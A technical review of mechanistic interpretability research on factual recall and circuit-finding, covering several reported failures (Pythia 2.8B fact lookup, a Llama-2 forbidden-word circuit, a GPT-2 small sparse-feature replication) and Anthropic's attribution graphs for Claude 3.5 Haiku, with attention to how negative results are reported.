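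## The failed attempt to explain factual recall in Pythia 2.8B

Lieberum and colleagues explained how Chinchilla picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but not how it finds the correct answer. In December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, five posts about a simpler case of that unexplained step, in which a model recalls what sport an athlete plays. They identified the layers that do the recalling but largely failed to work out how those layers do it, and they described this failure in a level of detail that researchers rarely give.

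### Why the team expected the circuit to be hard

Most analyses trace a circuit backwards from the output, which depends on only a few components mattering. Nobody knows how to do this well when thousands of neurons each contribute a little. Nanda and colleagues said that contributions are often spread out like this, "especially in non-cherry picked settings". That is the judgement of experienced researchers rather than a count, but if it is right, published circuits over-represent mechanisms concentrated in a few components. The team deliberately looked for a circuit spread across many components to study computation in superposition.

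Facts seemed likely to provide an example of superposition. A model can finish learning how to copy a name, but there are always more facts to learn, so training should favour packing them tightly. Names also share tokens, so the model usually can't store facts about a person under a single token. For example, it has to distinguish "Adam Smith" from "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith".

The team still chose the task and model partly for convenience. According to the second post from Google DeepMind, recalling athletes' sports offered many examples of each answer, and Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could do the task well for a large number of athletes. The behaviour, a one-word answer that is easy to check, is much like those in other circuit papers, but the team expected its mechanism to be harder to explain.

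### Reducing the model to five layers

Each prompt began with one worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished sentence in the same form about another athlete. The answer was always baseball, basketball or American football, so an example about golf would not favour any of them. The team started with several thousand athletes and kept the 1,500 for whom Pythia gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They acknowledged that this filter could introduce bias. If Pythia picked one of the three sports at random for 1,000 athletes whose sport it hadn't learned, about 333 picks would be right. Requiring high confidence reduces this bias but may not remove it.

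The team found three stages in recall. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 gather the tokens of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn these into a representation that contains the sport. Later attention heads, chiefly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

To isolate the middle stage, the team replaced the other two with simpler operations and checked how often the simplified model still gave the right sport.

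| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model, on the selected athletes | 100% |
| Sport read at layer 16 by a weighted sum taken from one head | 98% |
| Also without earlier text or attention from layer 2 onwards, read after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, read after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with MLP layer 1 also ablated | 81% |
| Final five-layer version, for two-token names only | 86% |

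The final version takes the sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname, and passes it through five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. Even before anyone tried to explain how these layers work, this version got the sport wrong for 14% of the athletes. Guessing would score 33%, and a simple classifier given only the summed name tokens scored about 50%, so most of the accuracy above chance comes from the five layers.

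Up to this point, the project resembles a successful circuit paper. The team located the behaviour, assigned a role to each stage and measured how much accuracy remained. If they had stopped here, readers might reasonably have counted factual recall as another explained behaviour.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The five layers have to respond to combinations of names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that is no evidence that someone called Michael Duncan does too. The third post from Google DeepMind tests two explanations of how the layers might do this.

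In the simpler account, called single-step detokenization, individual neurons detect the combinations. A neuron could calculate

max(0, M + J − 1)

where M is 1 if the first name is Michael and J is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 only when both are present. One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the team supposed that each neuron responds to many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons, with the errors cancelling out. This account makes three predictions, all of which failed:

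- **The layers should work independently**, because every neuron reads the name directly. But accuracy and other measures worsened significantly when the team ablated connections between the layers, especially those from layer 2. This alone is weak evidence, since layer 2 might only change the name tokens in some fixed way that later layers expect.
- **The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete.** The team found nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan and ablated each neuron in turn. A neuron's effect on one fact said almost nothing about its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between two years, those of Jordan's draft and of an Olympics.
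- **The neurons that write the sport should also detect the combination.** For the median athlete, only about 23% of the relevant signal came from neurons doing both. The rest mostly came from combinations that earlier neurons had already detected.

The third test used this quantity:

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first names, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surnames) + E(neither name)

E is a neuron's average activity. A perfect combination detector gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while a neuron that only adds up evidence from the two names gives 0. The team measured how much of this quantity arose inside the neurons that wrote the sport. The team made many subjective choices in setting up the test and did not want to rely on it too heavily, but the other two results support the same conclusion.

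In the second account, called hash and lookup, early layers scramble each name into a code unlike the code for any other name, even one that shares a token, and later layers look up that code. Scrambling would help because a neuron that adds up name tokens and fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

The evidence contradicted the hypothesis that the early layers only scramble names, which predicts that they contain no information about sports and process known and unknown names alike. A classifier's accuracy at reading the sport rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, though with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones as early as layer 1.

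Some evidence did favour a weaker version. If an MLP layer, f, simply added separate contributions from each name, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Most of the layers went 60% to 70% of the way towards completely breaking this equality, compared with 20% to 40% for layers with shuffled weights. Training had apparently strengthened the effect, but the layers could also be doing many other things.

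The team also found a neuron in layer 5 that looked like part of a lookup. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete about 89% of the time, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It partly amplified information that earlier layers had already computed. It also fired on apparently unrelated text, including the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". One experiment seemed to show that the neuron recognised individual players. The team later realised that the result could have come from a general signal for baseball, and published the experiment anyway as a lesson.

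The strong form of hash and lookup is therefore false. The weaker form has not been ruled out, partly because it predicts so little. The post calls it "really hard to falsify", which is a good reason not to count it as an explanation.

### Early layers as a lookup table

After six or seven person-months of full-time work, the team essentially gave up on explaining the five layers. As a workaround, Nanda and colleagues suggest treating the early layers like the table that supplies each token's initial list of numbers, but with an entry for each known name. Later layers can extract a person's sport or team from the entry, and researchers can study what it contains without knowing how the model computed it.

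This simplification works fairly well for athletes, since removing the text before the name made little difference to reading the sport. It is less accurate for text in general. The team found that early layers depend mostly on nearby tokens, but even layer 0 makes some use of more distant ones.

The fourth post from Google DeepMind argues that there may be nothing more to find inside the table. It defines pure memorisation as a task in which known examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. Knowing LeBron James's team, for example, doesn't tell anyone which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

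1. A circuit explanation needs intermediate steps that mean something, such as "this name occurred twice".
2. A meaningful step that helped with the task would apply to many examples, and so would help with new ones.
3. In pure memorisation nothing helps with new examples, so there are no such steps.
4. All that remains is a list of how strongly each neuron responds to each example, perhaps 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The network's output is a sum of such lists.

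On this view, the only complete explanation of the lookup is the table of athletes and sports itself.

The argument is plausible, but it came after the failure, and the team conceded that recalling athletes' sports is not pure memorisation, since some surnames are informative by themselves and a name's cultural origin may be a clue. The argument also does not exclude structure in how the model organises the table. For instance, each neuron might provide weak, independent evidence for an answer, which the network then adds up. The team mentioned this possibility but saw no efficient way to search all such hypotheses. It also noted that 1,500 facts are few compared with 50,000 neurons, so the data might not have been enough to distinguish between explanations.

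If the argument is right, the well-known circuits come from behaviours where meaningful steps ought to exist. These behaviours, such as copying a name or continuing a sequence, follow rules that apply to new examples. We would learn little from explaining them about how language models store and recall facts, which is much of what makes the models useful.

### The toy experiments left out of the posts

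The first post says several times that the fourth contains work on toy models of one or two MLP layers, trained to map pairs of integers to random labels. The first post also reports that these were no easier to interpret than Pythia. But the fourth post contains no such experiments. A commenter, LawrenceC, pointed this out, and added in January 2024 that the authors had explained privately that they ran several toy experiments but left them out because the results were "uniformly negative". Another commenter read the whole fourth post looking for the toy model and asked what they had missed.

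This is a documented case of unreported failures inside a published negative result. The team disclosed the outcome in a sentence of the first post, but readers can't find out how many toy models the team trained or which methods it tried on them.

Those details would have been useful because the toy models were the cleanest test of the memorisation argument. The labels were random, so surnames and other clues were uninformative, and the researchers knew all the data. A thorough search that found nothing would be decent evidence that such networks contain no meaningful steps, while a brief one would mostly show that the available methods were inadequate. This team published a long account of a failure and still did not write up these experiments, so teams that publish only successes probably leave out more.

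Nanda reviewed the project about a year later for an annual review of posts on the forum LessWrong, calling the idea good in advance but the results "fairly negative". Nanda had concluded that researchers should try other approaches, such as transcoders (networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using features that are easier to interpret). The project had also taken much longer than it should have, and little later work had built on it. Nanda still considered it one of the most trustworthy studies of factual recall, while admitting to bias. In 2023, the team had called the failure evidence against fully reverse-engineering a model, but said they were not significantly more pessimistic about the field's relevance to AI safety. In the review, Nanda likewise credited the project with prompting a move away from the more ambitious goal.

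### Successful papers on the same behaviour

Other papers report success in explaining factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues had traced it to MLP layers that act while the model processes the subject's name. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) mainly studied Pythia 2.8B, the model used in the failed project, and the facts they studied included which sports athletes play.

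They found that the model adds up several partial answers. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read the name of the landmark and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others read "country" and raise the scores of many countries. Some heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" ends up with the highest score because all of these contribute to it. Some of the heads that read the subject act regardless of the question, raising the score of "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.

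The two projects are compatible because they address different stages of recall. Chughtai and colleagues assume that early layers have already looked up facts about the subject, and explain how later layers use them. The failed project tried to explain the lookup. Nanda worked on both, so the difference in outcome probably reflects the stage more than the researchers' skill. Someone who read only the successful paper could easily conclude that researchers understand how Pythia recalls facts, even though the paper assumes the lookup has already happened and nobody had managed to explain that step.

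Simplified pictures can widen this gap. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates recall with a diagram of a case it calls idealised, in which a Michael Jordan feature connects directly to facts about Jordan within a single MLP. In Pythia, the lookup took several layers, and the team could not trace it to particular neurons.

### Work on the early layers since 2025

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) made the most direct progress in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or thing. For each of 200 popular entities, they ran varied prompts through Qwen2.5-7B and scored every neuron by the square of its average activity divided by how much that activity varied. For 99% of entities, the top-scoring neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

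They then multiplied each neuron's activity by a negative number. Doing this to the Obama neuron cut a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The researchers also replaced the name in a question with "X" and switched on the matching neuron. The right answer was then among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron. This test covered only the 109 questions that the model answered correctly with the name present, and the researchers chose the best strength for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the result.

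Nanda and colleagues had given one neuron per entity as an example of an interpretable scheme, but thought it too inefficient for a model to use. Qwen2.5-7B seems to do something similar for many popular entities, presumably the ones for which a dedicated neuron is most useful. But the neurons are not always specific to one entity, since the same neuron ranked first for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Yona and colleagues also describe the neurons as access points to facts stored elsewhere, so it remains unexplained how the model gets from the neuron to the facts.

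The main results come from the model where the effect was clearest, as the paper says. An appendix reports the other model families:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of those, passed the "X" test |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Pythia was not among the models tested. These figures make it risky to assume that the same search would have rescued the earlier project.

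Another line of work builds networks that store facts instead of analyzing trained ones. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, say that the mechanisms of fact storage in language models are still unclear. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a fairly simple design in which the number of facts stored per parameter scales as it does in trained MLPs. This weakens one reason for pessimism by showing that efficient storage can be understandable, but it doesn't show that trained language models use the same design.

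Other recent studies do not reach the step at which the Pythia team failed. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found, in twelve models, a two-stage mechanism that joins fragments of a word in the early layers. The method requires words that also exist as a single token, so the study does not show whether the mechanism applies to most names. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similarly spread-out lookup in diffusion models, which generate text by a different procedure. Restoring layer-0 attention together with MLP layers 1 to 8 recovered 94% of the effect, but no single MLP layer accounted for more than about 3%.

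Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that researchers have made little progress in understanding how a network's parameters carry out its computations. Their method works directly on the parameters, the level at which the Pythia project failed, and breaks them into simple parts. They applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and their two detailed circuit studies cover gendered pronouns and closing brackets, not factual recall.

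## Two smaller projects that reported failure

Google DeepMind's team worked full-time for months on factual recall before giving up. Two smaller teams also reported failing to find a circuit. One studied how Llama-2, a chat model from Meta, avoids a word that its instructions forbid. The other tried to explain individual predictions by GPT-2 small with an algorithm that finds circuits automatically.

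### A forbidden word in Llama-2

Forbidden Facts, a 2023 project, gave Llama-2 conflicting instructions. The model had to answer truthfully in one word, but a particular word was forbidden. For example, it had to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" without saying "California". Forbidding the right answer cut the model's odds of answering correctly by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one.

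The odds of an answer are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability. If the model starts at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, cutting the odds a thousandfold leaves the probability at about 9%. The team measured effects by the logarithm of the odds, which shows changes near 0% and 100% that are easy to miss in the probabilities. Going from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point but requires the model to raise the answer's logit by 9.22.

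Any circuit for this behaviour has to act through the components whose outputs add up at the last token. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 1,057 of them: the initial token representation, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. The team used a form of path patching to measure how much each one directly suppressed the right answer, then patched more and more of them, starting with the strongest. About 35 were enough to account for the whole effect. If those 35 contributed equally and independently, each would lower the odds of the right answer by only about 18%. The real contributions were unequal, but the calculation gives some idea of how small each component's share of a large effect can be.

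Seven of the 35 components were MLPs, which the team set aside because there was so little earlier work on reverse-engineering them. The other 28 were attention heads, which differed in what they attended to and how that affected the output. The team then concentrated on the strongest heads, but even these didn't follow reliable rules. Some lowered the score of whatever word they attended to, which could be a word that wasn't forbidden. The researchers saw no way to describe the full circuit, so they ended the project and wrote that they had "mostly failed".

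Other teams have published fairly similar findings as successes. The Mary-and-John and Chinchilla circuits also had dozens of components, some of them poorly understood, although those teams could sort most of their heads into a few types and the Llama-2 team could not. Still, a less demanding team might have described the strongest heads and left the rest to future work. The Llama-2 team admits in its forum post that it mostly failed, but the abstract of its paper presents the 35 components as a finding and mentions "roadblocks".

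A software fault could have produced a false negative here. The library the team used to read Llama-2's internal values had converted the model incorrectly. The converted model still wrote coherent text, so nobody noticed the error until late in the project. Rerunning the experiments with corrected code gave essentially the same results.

### Whether a short explanation exists

After the failure, the team proposed that some behaviours may be computationally irreducible. Stephen Wolfram originally applied this idea to cellular automata, grids of cells that update by fixed rules. Some automata are so complicated that the only way to predict their behaviour is to run them. If a model's behaviour were like this, no explanation of it would be simpler than the model's own computation.

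The team argued that a faithful explanation could not be simple because it would have to include all the odd rules the model's heads follow. That may be true, but a computation can lack a simple explanation without being irreducible. A list of 35 components with a rule for each would be ugly, but far shorter than a computation with 7 billion parameters. The team had barely looked at the MLPs, so its search could not rule out such a list.

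A failed search can't show that no short explanation exists, because the researchers may have used the wrong method or stopped too soon. The team acknowledged that proving irreducibility would be roughly equivalent to calculating the behaviour's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, which no general procedure can do. They called their proposal a conjecture and gave some evidence against it. They had not found the same faults in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, though they had not tried very hard. One of them later added that the larger model had 34 suppressing components, almost as many as the smaller one, and that these might be cleaner. If so, the mess is a property of the smaller model rather than the behaviour.

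The task may also have made the mechanism look worse than it is. One reader pointed out that Llama-2's training data probably contained few instructions like this. The components may normally do something subtler, such as avoiding certain words in certain circumstances while keeping the output coherent, in which case some overlap with related words would be unsurprising.

Failed searches would be better evidence if researchers measured how much of the behavior their partial explanations accounted for, as Redwood Research did for induction heads. If a team did the same for the forbidden word and found that each gain in the score required many more rules, irreducibility would be more plausible, though still unproven. The Llama-2 result mainly shows that one team, using 2023 methods, did not find an explanation that satisfied it.

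### An automatic method on GPT-2 small

The second project began with an algorithm meant to remove much of the manual work. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trace circuits through the features of sparse autoencoders instead of through heads and neurons. The researcher doesn't need a hypothesis about the mechanism, because the algorithm scores every feature by its estimated effect on the model's loss:

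score = f × ∂L/∂f

Here f is the feature's activity, L is the loss, and ∂L/∂f is the rate at which the loss changes with the activity. Suppose a feature has an activity of 2, and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of activity. The score is −0.6, so switching the feature off should raise the loss by about 0.6. The algorithm keeps the features with the largest scores in absolute value and estimates their effects on one another in a similar way. The result is a graph leading from the prompt to the prediction.

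David Udell and collaborators reimplemented this for GPT-2 small through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They aimed either to explain some natural behaviour fully in terms of autoencoder features or to show that such circuits fail as full explanations. A negative result would therefore answer their question, which may have made it easier to write up.

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* (Udell, 2024) had used a slower method to find features that persist from layer to layer on the prompt "Copyright (C", including one for words beginning with C. The new method passed a basic first check by recovering that feature too.

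The main test was whether each step back through the graph helped to explain the prediction. The team started with the last feature before the output, reasoning that if it made no sense, earlier features could not make up for it. For each of five prompts, they took the highest-scoring feature and looked at which tokens it promoted.

| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promoted |
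|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Computer code |

The team counted two of the five, the closing bracket and "question", as correct. It then traced these two one step further back, and the explanation failed there too. Of the three strongest influences on each feature, two had no clear meaning and the third was a feature for casual exclamations, the same one in both graphs even though the two prompts have little in common.

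The team used only five prompts and judged them by eye. The basketball prompt is arguably a partial success, since a feature for the surnames of people called Michael explains part of why the model predicts "Jordan". A more generous reader might therefore count three successes out of five. Even with that count, the earlier steps were supposed to supply the reasons for the prediction, and they did not do so in either case the team pursued.

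The write-up also describes how easily the same graphs could have been made to look better. Anyone scanning a graph could often find a sensible, informative feature to show readers, and removing a feature with a clear meaning usually changed the output in a sensible way. A paper that presented a few such features would have described each one accurately, but it would have given the impression that the graphs explained the predictions, which the team had concluded they did not.

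Udell and collaborators blamed the autoencoders. Each autoencoder approximates the model's activity at a single place, and the team suspected that these local approximations could not be combined into an explanation. They thought an approximation spanning several layers would fix this, because Anthropic had recently used one to explain how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it on GPT-2 small. Anthropic also used a different model and different prompts, so we can't tell from its success whether spanning layers made the difference.

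### Thousands of circuits and how they were checked

The negative result seems hard to reconcile with the headline claim of *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the method had discovered thousands of circuits automatically. Marks and colleagues found these circuits in Pythia-70M, a model about half the size of GPT-2 small. They grouped places in a large collection of text where the model seemed to predict the next token in a similar way, for example by comparing how training on each one would change the model's weights. They then treated each group as a behaviour and ran the algorithm on it.

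The algorithm returns a graph for whatever text it receives, so "thousands" is the number of graphs produced, whether or not they explain a behaviour. Udell's five unsatisfying graphs would have counted too. Marks and colleagues put the circuits online without labels and called evaluating them "an important open problem". They discuss two groups in detail, one in which the model continues sequences such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2" and one in which it predicts "to" before a verb. Each group looked like a single behaviour but turned out to involve more than one mechanism. This supports their view that the circuits can provide useful insights, but we can't tell from two examples how many of the others are understandable.

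They tested the method much more thoroughly on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B. On sentences not used to find the circuits, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. When the nodes were neurons instead of features, explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. However, the faithfulness test ignored the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. The circuits also included error nodes, which stand for activity the autoencoders failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. Removing the error nodes for the model's running sum severely disrupted its performance.

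Their completeness test was less demanding than its name suggests. They removed the circuit from the model and checked whether the model could still do the task. Removing only a few nodes was enough to make it fail, so those nodes were necessary. But a circuit that was missing many parts could still pass this test, as long as the parts it contained were necessary.

The circuits that Marks and colleagues explained in detail were also much less faithful than the larger ones. To keep the number of features manageable, they chose small circuits for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". Pythia's circuit had 86 nodes and Gemma's had 223, and each had a faithfulness of 0.21. The circuits suggest a clear account of how the models detect whether the subject is singular or plural and carry that information past the intervening clause, but they reproduce only about a fifth of the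 behaviour.

The best evidence for the method comes from a practical use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The Pythia version mostly learned to detect gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers inspected the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and removed them. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing random features made almost no difference. The algorithm evidently found features that affected the classifier's answers and that people could label correctly, but the experiment did not require anyone to understand the connections between them.

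This makes the two results easier to reconcile. Udell and collaborators also found individual features that made sense, but they objected to the chain of reasons leading to a prediction. They were explaining single prompts, whereas Marks and colleagues averaged over many examples, which should reduce the influence of accidental features. The replication therefore doesn't refute the agreement or classifier results, but it gives readers a reason not to treat the thousands of unlabelled circuits as explanations.

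### Where negative results appear

*Sparse Feature Circuits* appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, as did the Mary-and-John study. The Llama-2 team published its paper at two smaller workshops at another conference, NeurIPS, and explained the failure most fully in the forum post. Udell's negative result appeared only as a forum post, on 22 July 2025. The post describes the work as "from a while back", when the algorithm was new. The algorithm came out in 2024, while Udell was still working on the earlier study, so the result probably went unreported for several months, perhaps about a year. In a list of Udell's posts, the earlier study, which was more positive, has 53 points and seven comments, while the failure has 23 points and no comments. Two posts are too few to show that readers prefer good news, but such a response gives researchers little reason to write up the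 next failure.

Written accounts exist of at least two other abandoned or unsuccessful attempts. Anthropic's interpretability team tried to find the features that very small networks, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, use to recognise handwritten digits. It expected this to be easier than studying language models. The team found features resembling templates for different ways of drawing each digit, but could not tell whether the networks used them or whether they were just clusters of similar images. It switched to language models, which led to a successful paper, and afterwards described the earlier attempt in an informal update. The attempt also suggests that the smallest models are not always the easiest to explain.

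The other account, *Gemma2 Lists*, asks what makes a small Google model end a list. The model gave about five items when asked for a short list and about 30 when asked for a long one. The project switched off the five most important features in each of several autoencoders and regenerated the lists. For the autoencoder at the start of the network, the lists grew by 22 items on average. But those features were closely related to the word "short" in the prompt, so switching them off may simply have masked the instruction. The project concluded that it had not established a mechanism and that simpler methods might control the lists just as well.

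With the Pythia project, that makes five written accounts of failure:

| Attempt | Where the account appeared | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden word, Llama-2 | Two workshops and a forum post | 2023 |
| Factual recall, Pythia 2.8B | Series of online posts | December 2023 |
| Handwritten digits, small image networks | Informal team update | January 2024 |
| Ending a list, Gemma 2 2B | Personal website | October 2024 |
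| Single predictions, GPT-2 small | Forum post | July 2025 |

None of these five accounts is a main-conference paper, and only one is a workshop paper. The count leaves out studies that dropped one explanation but kept other findings, such as the one on GPT-2 small and "the keys". Other accounts surely exist, and five are not enough to estimate how many attempts failed. Informal publication is not itself a sign of failure, since Redwood Research and Anthropic have published some of their best-known positive results on forums or their own websites.

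Researchers can submit negative results to some formal venues. In 2024, the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, another machine-learning conference, invited "rigorous negative results" among other less standard contributions. Its 2026 announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, welcomed work at any stage. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which covers language processing generally, held its seventh edition in 2026 and asked authors to nominate the original positive work for a joint discussion. That same year, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a reproducibility challenge that encouraged negative results. Its organisers noted that narrow critical work often lacks "an appropriate venue".

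These invitations suit some failures better than others. Udell's replication would have fitted the BlackboxNLP challenge well because it tested a published method, whereas the list-ending project had no earlier result to test. The negative-results workshop could have taken the list-ending project, but its organizers especially want failures with some explanation of why they happened, and a researcher who has given up on a circuit may not have one.

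## Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues, unusually, report how often their method worked. Their March 2025 paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, arrives at particular answers. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". Interpreting that figure requires knowing how the method works and where it breaks down, which Ameisen and colleagues explain in the companion paper.

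### From a prompt to a diagram

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers used six steps to find out which.

To get around superposition, the team trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose features imitate the MLP layers' outputs. Each feature reads the running sum at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training penalises both inaccurate imitation and the use of many features at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. The replacement model is Haiku with its MLPs swapped for these features.

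The replacement model imitates Haiku imperfectly, so for a given prompt the researchers add back whatever is missing at each layer and position. These corrections are called error nodes. The researchers also fix each attention head's pattern at its value in Haiku's original run. The corrected model gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, but these steps guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

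**Calculating the connections.** With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

contribution = activity of the source feature × weight of the connection

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input (the numbers are invented). A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions, including those from error nodes.

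A pruning algorithm adds up each node's influence on the answer along every path through the graph. By default, it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence, then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about one connection in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary.

Researchers labelled features and grouped them by hand. They labelled a feature by reading passages that activate it and checking which tokens it promotes, then grouped features with similar roles. For a prompt about the acronym of a "Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered, so the researchers combined them. They also tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

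The diagram for the Dallas prompt shows two paths from Dallas to Austin, one through Texas and one direct. When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. The team also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features found on a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer.

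The intervention tests are less strict than they may sound. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change an answer, so the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their original activity. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The way the intervention works guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they put most weight on changes in Haiku's output.

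### What counts towards the quarter

Lindsey and colleagues say the success rate is difficult to quantify precisely before giving their estimate. They don't report with the estimate how many prompts they tried, how they chose them or what counted as a satisfying insight. Five successes in 20 attempts and 500 in 2,000 would both be a quarter, but the first would be a very rough guide to how well the method works on other prompts.

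How the team picked the prompts probably matters more. The companion paper describes a set of short prompts the team wrote while developing the method, such as "5 + 3 =" and "The opposite of 'hot' is", and a set of 260 randomly selected passages the team used to score graphs. A quarter of the random passages would be more impressive than a quarter of the hand-written prompts, but the team does not link the estimate to either set. The prompts behind the estimate can't have included many long ones, because the team had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens.

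Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A prompt could therefore count as a success because its graph revealed one interesting path among many unexplained ones. The quarter of prompts counted as successes does not measure how much of Haiku's behaviour researchers can explain.

The published cases are a further selection from the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample. They report that when the method works, a trained user can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture within an hour or two. This speed helps exploration, but it also makes it easy to look at many prompts and write up the best.

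In the poetry study, the team found features for planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems it examined. In one poem, Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, and suppressing the "rabbit" features made it write a line ending in "habit". Where the team found no such features, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may lack features for the planned words. Haiku may therefore plan more often than the team could detect.

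Lindsey and colleagues also list the kinds of prompt on which the method gives no insight:

- The reasoning extends over sentences or paragraphs, with no single decisive token.
- The prompt is long.
- The model takes many internal steps before answering.
- The prompt mentions obscure things or uses disguised language.
- The researcher wants to know why the model did *not* do something.
- The answer is a copy of an earlier word.

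The first three rule out much of what people use language models for. But the last is one of the simplest and best-studied behaviours in the field, so simplicity alone doesn't determine whether the method succeeds. It succeeds when the interesting part of a behaviour happens in the MLP layers, over a few steps, using concepts for which the transcoder has features.

The list matters for safety because a hidden problem could easily fall outside those limits. Lindsey and colleagues think their tools might catch some concerning reasoning by luck, but they would treat finding nothing as only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

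### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues took most of their measurements on a smaller research model with 18 layers. Some of the numbers they report are averages, while others come from a single graph that the paper links as an example.

| Measurement | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model's top token matches the original's | 50% | Random passages, on tokens the original predicted correctly with under 80% confidence |
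| Completeness score | 0.80 | One prompt, ending in "telephone" |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | The same prompt |
| Correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of ablation | 0.72 | Average over 20 prompts |
| Similarity in direction of the two models' responses, one layer after a disturbance | About 0.8 | Average over choices of layer |

The first result comes from the replacement model without error nodes. The test behind the 50% figure was strict in one way, because the team excluded tokens that the original model predicted easily, and a single mistake in any layer can spoil the output.

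The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the influence on the answer that traces all the way back to the prompt instead of to an error node. Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from interpretable sources, and each path has three steps. Completeness would be 80%, but only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the influence would trace back to the prompt. A simpler transcoder, whose features write to only one layer, shows the same effect. Its graphs generally have longer paths, and on the "telephone" prompt it scored 0.78 for completeness, almost as much as the cross-layer version, but only 0.37 for replacement.

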